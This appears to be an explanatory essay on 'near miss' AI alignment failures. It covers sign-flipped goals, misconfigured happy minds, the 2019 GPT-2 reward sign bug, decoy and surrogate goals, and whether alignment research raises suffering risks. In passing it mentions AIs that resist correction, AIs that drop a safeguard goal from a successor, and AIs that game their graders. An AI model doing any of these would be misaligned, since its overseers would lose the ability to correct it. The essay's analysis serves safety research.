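How bad a near miss is depends on one's moral views. Suppose a paperclip maximiser runs a billion conscious programs to manage its factories, and all of them are miserable. Another AI sets out to fill space with happy minds and makes a trillion, but 1% of them are miserable. That is ten times as many miserable minds as the paperclip maximiser made, along with 990 billion happy ones. Someone who adds up happiness and suffering would much prefer the second future, but someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering would prefer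 the first.

### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

In Tomasik's SignFlip example, people give an AI a perfect account of human values and tell it to maximise them. A cosmic ray then flips one bit in the computer's memory, which puts a minus sign in front of the goal. Like the hospital AI with the reversed sign, this AI seeks the worst outcome by human standards, but in every galaxy it can reach. The more accurately people have described their values, the worse the result. If people had persuaded the developers that insects matter, for example, the future would also contain vast numbers of tormented ants.

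Error-correcting memory could deal with cosmic rays, so Tomasik worries slightly more about human slips. In 2016 hackers sent a fake security warning to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. A member of the campaign's IT staff replied that it was "a legitimate email", and the hackers got into Podesta's account. The staff member later said he had meant to type "illegitimate", whereas a reply of gibberish would have been harmless.

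In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it builds abnormal brains that suffer from something like severe depression or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects far less suffering per unit of resources than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause any. The scenario requires someone to want a universe full of happy minds, which is plausible. According to *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, utilitarians at AI companies already imagine a cosmos of blissful AIs.

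Concern for more kinds of creatures could make this kind of near miss worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so by a crude count an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computation needed for one human. If a cow's suffering matters a quarter as much as a human's, 28 miserable cows are as bad as seven miserable humans. An AI that had learned to care about cows might choose to make them because they need less computation, and then get their minds wrong.

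### How the risk might rise and fall

Tomasik compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve in economics, on which tax revenue is zero at tax rates of 0% and 100% and peaks somewhere in between. With no alignment research, the AI resembles a paperclip maximiser and there is almost no risk of a near miss. Perfect research also avoids a near miss, because the AI has the right goals. The risk is highest somewhere between these extremes.

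A simple model produces such a curve. Let x measure progress in alignment research from 0 to 1. Suppose the AI's goals concern minds with probability x, and that if they do, the AI gets the minds' welfare right with probability x. The chance of a near miss is then x(1 − x). As research progresses, this risk rises from zero to 25% when x is 0.5, then falls to 9% when x is 0.9 and to zero when x is 1.

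The real curve could peak anywhere, and AI development may already be past the peak. Because of how developers train language models, future systems may well care about minds in some way even without further research. If the chance of that were fixed at 95%, the risk of a near miss would be 0.95(1 − x), which falls with any progress. This is a good but not conclusive reply to the fear that alignment research will turn a harmless paperclip maximiser into something worse. An AI that cared only about pleasing its grader might have no interest in minds at all, and better training could still make it care about them in a flawed way.

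The curve also leaves out suffering from causes other than near misses. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, jonleighton and david-veldran (2026) warn that an AI aligned with society's present values could lock in their moral blind spots. For example, DiGiovanni cites an estimate that people killed about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020. An AI that perfectly shared the values behind this might permit something similar on a much larger scale.

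### One part in a million

Tomasik roughly calculates when giving an AI a concern for suffering could backfire. Suppose the future would by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, and call the maximum 1. An AI with this concern removes all suffering if everything works, but with probability p its goal gets reversed and it creates the maximum instead. The expected suffering is then p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, compared with 0.000001 without the concern, so the concern does more harm than good if p is greater than one in a million. If p were one in 10,000, the concern would multiply expected suffering by 100.

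The result depends on there being little suffering to remove and enormous room to add more, and on counting only suffering. The threshold changes a great deal if happiness counts too. The table assumes that a working AI would create as much happiness as possible, and that there would otherwise be almost none.

| What counts | Chance of reversal above which the concern does harm |
|---|---|
| Only suffering | 0.0001% |
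| Both, but suffering 1,000 times as much | 0.1% |
| Both equally | 50% |
| Only happiness | None |

Someone who counts only happiness has almost nothing to lose from a reversal, because the default future contains hardly any happiness for the AI to destroy.

Nobody knows the value of p, but developers could reduce it. Tomasik suggests having several teams specify the goal independently. If three teams each had a 1% chance of getting the sign wrong, and their errors were independent, the chance that all three would get it wrong would be one in a million. But teams that copied the same code might all make the same mistake.

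Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and is undecided about whether concern for suffering does more harm than good overall. He suspects that this concern is quite positive among people who can study these problems, but he is less sure about trying to write it into an AI.

### The sign error at OpenAI

A mistake like SignFlip has happened in a real AI system. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. A reward model learned from people's choices among four continuations, and a penalty for moving too far from the original model kept the text natural. When this worked, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

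While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model was trained to get the worst ratings while still writing natural language. The instructions had told people to rate sexually explicit text very negatively, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when it was given an innocent passage to continue.

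The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving the people who rate the text a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, so that any of them could stop a training run that was going wrong.

DiGiovanni describes this as a low-stakes example of a near miss. It is good evidence that a small mistake can reverse the goal a system learns, and that the result can be what Ziegler and colleagues call "maximally bad output" rather than nonsense. It is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because the error was obvious to anyone who read the text and GPT-2 couldn't stop people from fixing it. A reversal would be dangerous if nobody noticed it until the AI was too powerful to correct.

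Training can also produce something like a reversal without a bug. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) found that reward models trained on 1,000 harmful preferences in one field, such as medicine, came to prefer harmful answers in most other fields. A narrow fault also spread in the experiments on emergent misalignment.

### Reasons to doubt that near misses are worse

An indifferent AI might cause a great deal of suffering as a by-product. DiGiovanni suggests that it could run detailed simulations of evolution to predict how alien civilisations behave, and that the simulated creatures might be conscious. It could also cause suffering in conflicts with other AIs. A paperclip maximiser would accept this suffering if it led to more paperclips.

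Tomasik points out that the nearly aligned AI in MisconfiguredMinds could still understand human values well enough to avoid creating minds in unbearable pain. Another nearly aligned AI might have such a distorted idea of consciousness that it created far fewer conscious minds than a perfectly aligned one would. He therefore doesn't think it's obvious that nearly aligned AIs carry more total risk of suffering than paperclip maximisers do.

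Exact reversal also seems unlikely. SignFlip describes an AI whose whole goal is written in one place, where changing a single symbol can reverse it. A trained neural network has no such symbol, and changing one of its billions of numbers would be very unlikely to turn kindness into cruelty. A wrong sign in the training code could reverse the goal, as it did at OpenAI, but developers who test a model before releasing it have many chances to notice.

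Milder near misses happen in ordinary life, which suggests that the general idea isn't pure speculation. Tomasik mentions a Buddhist tradition of buying captive animals to set them free. It has become a business in which hunters trap birds for people to release, then wait nearby to catch them again. If nobody cared about the birds, nobody would trap them for this purpose. But Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals still prevents more suffering than it causes. Basic human instincts also make it hard to imagine most people wanting to create as much suffering as possible, and an AI might not have those instincts.

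### Keeping goals far from their opposites

In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, which he last updated in 2017, Yudkowsky argues that designers should keep an AI's design far from any design that poses a hyperexistential risk. This is the risk of an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. An AI with a complete description of human values is too close to such a design, because a single flipped minus sign would make it do the opposite of what people value. The description also makes the AI easier to blackmail, since an enemy could threaten to bring about whatever the AI considered worst.

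One apparent solution is to add a decoy to the AI's goal by defining the worst possible event as someone writing a certain meaningless code on a piece of paper. If the sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. But Yudkowsky expects that an AI able to revise its own goals would remove the decoy. It would realise that nobody would make such papers unless its goal mentioned them, so the best way to prevent them would be to leave that part out of its successor's goal. Designers could instead choose a harmless event that sometimes happens anyway, but they would have to weight it carefully so that the AI didn't spend all its effort preventing it.

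Yudkowsky prefers not to give an early AI a full account of human values. The AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any side effects that its operators hadn't approved. If it learned from labelled examples, people could give the same label to death and to everything worse than death. In the hospital example, they might give zero marks to both server rooms and deliberate harm. An AI with the sign reversed would then have no reason to choose deliberate harm over server rooms.

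This safeguard has a drawback. One reader objects that such an AI wouldn't help a severely ill patient who was begging to die, because it would treat nothing as worse than death. Another asks how an AI could learn what people value without learning what they dislike, since valuing something means preferring it to something else. This second objection is stronger now than it was in 2017, because language models learn about torture and despair from human writing. Developers have much more control over what they reward than over what a model knows.

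Later researchers have extended the idea to other kinds of failure. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* (Baumann, 2018) discusses fail-safe measures, which are meant to keep an AI from causing vast suffering even if the main attempt to make it safe fails. Another proposal is to give an AI a "surrogate goal" by training it to also care about something harmless, so that anyone threatening it would target that instead of people. Like Yudkowsky's decoy, this works only if the AI keeps the extra goal.

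### What this means for alignment research

MichaelStJules (2021) points out in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks...* that some futures in which AI kills everyone would contain little suffering, so work that prevents extinction could make vast suffering more likely. DiGiovanni likewise doubts that alignment research reliably reduces s-risks. Such research could prevent an uncontrolled AI from exploiting conscious programs or starting wars with other AIs, but it could also make near misses more likely or help a cruel ruler control a powerful AI.

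Near-miss risk is not a good argument for stopping alignment research. Even if that risk is still rising, less research would also raise the chance of extinction and of losing everything good that people might create. Someone who cared only about preventing suffering might accept those risks, but they would still have to show that an indifferent AI would cause less suffering than a nearly aligned one, which nobody has done.

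The argument is stronger as a guide to which research to do first. It is a reason not to give an early AI a complete set of human values and the power to act on them before anyone can check the result. It is also a reason to work on AIs that let people correct them, because developers would then have more time to find a reversed sign or a mistaken idea of happiness. Tomasik thinks research aimed at avoiding near misses would probably achieve more than increasing or reducing alignment research overall. One simple precaution could be to let the people who rate an AI's answers stop its training.
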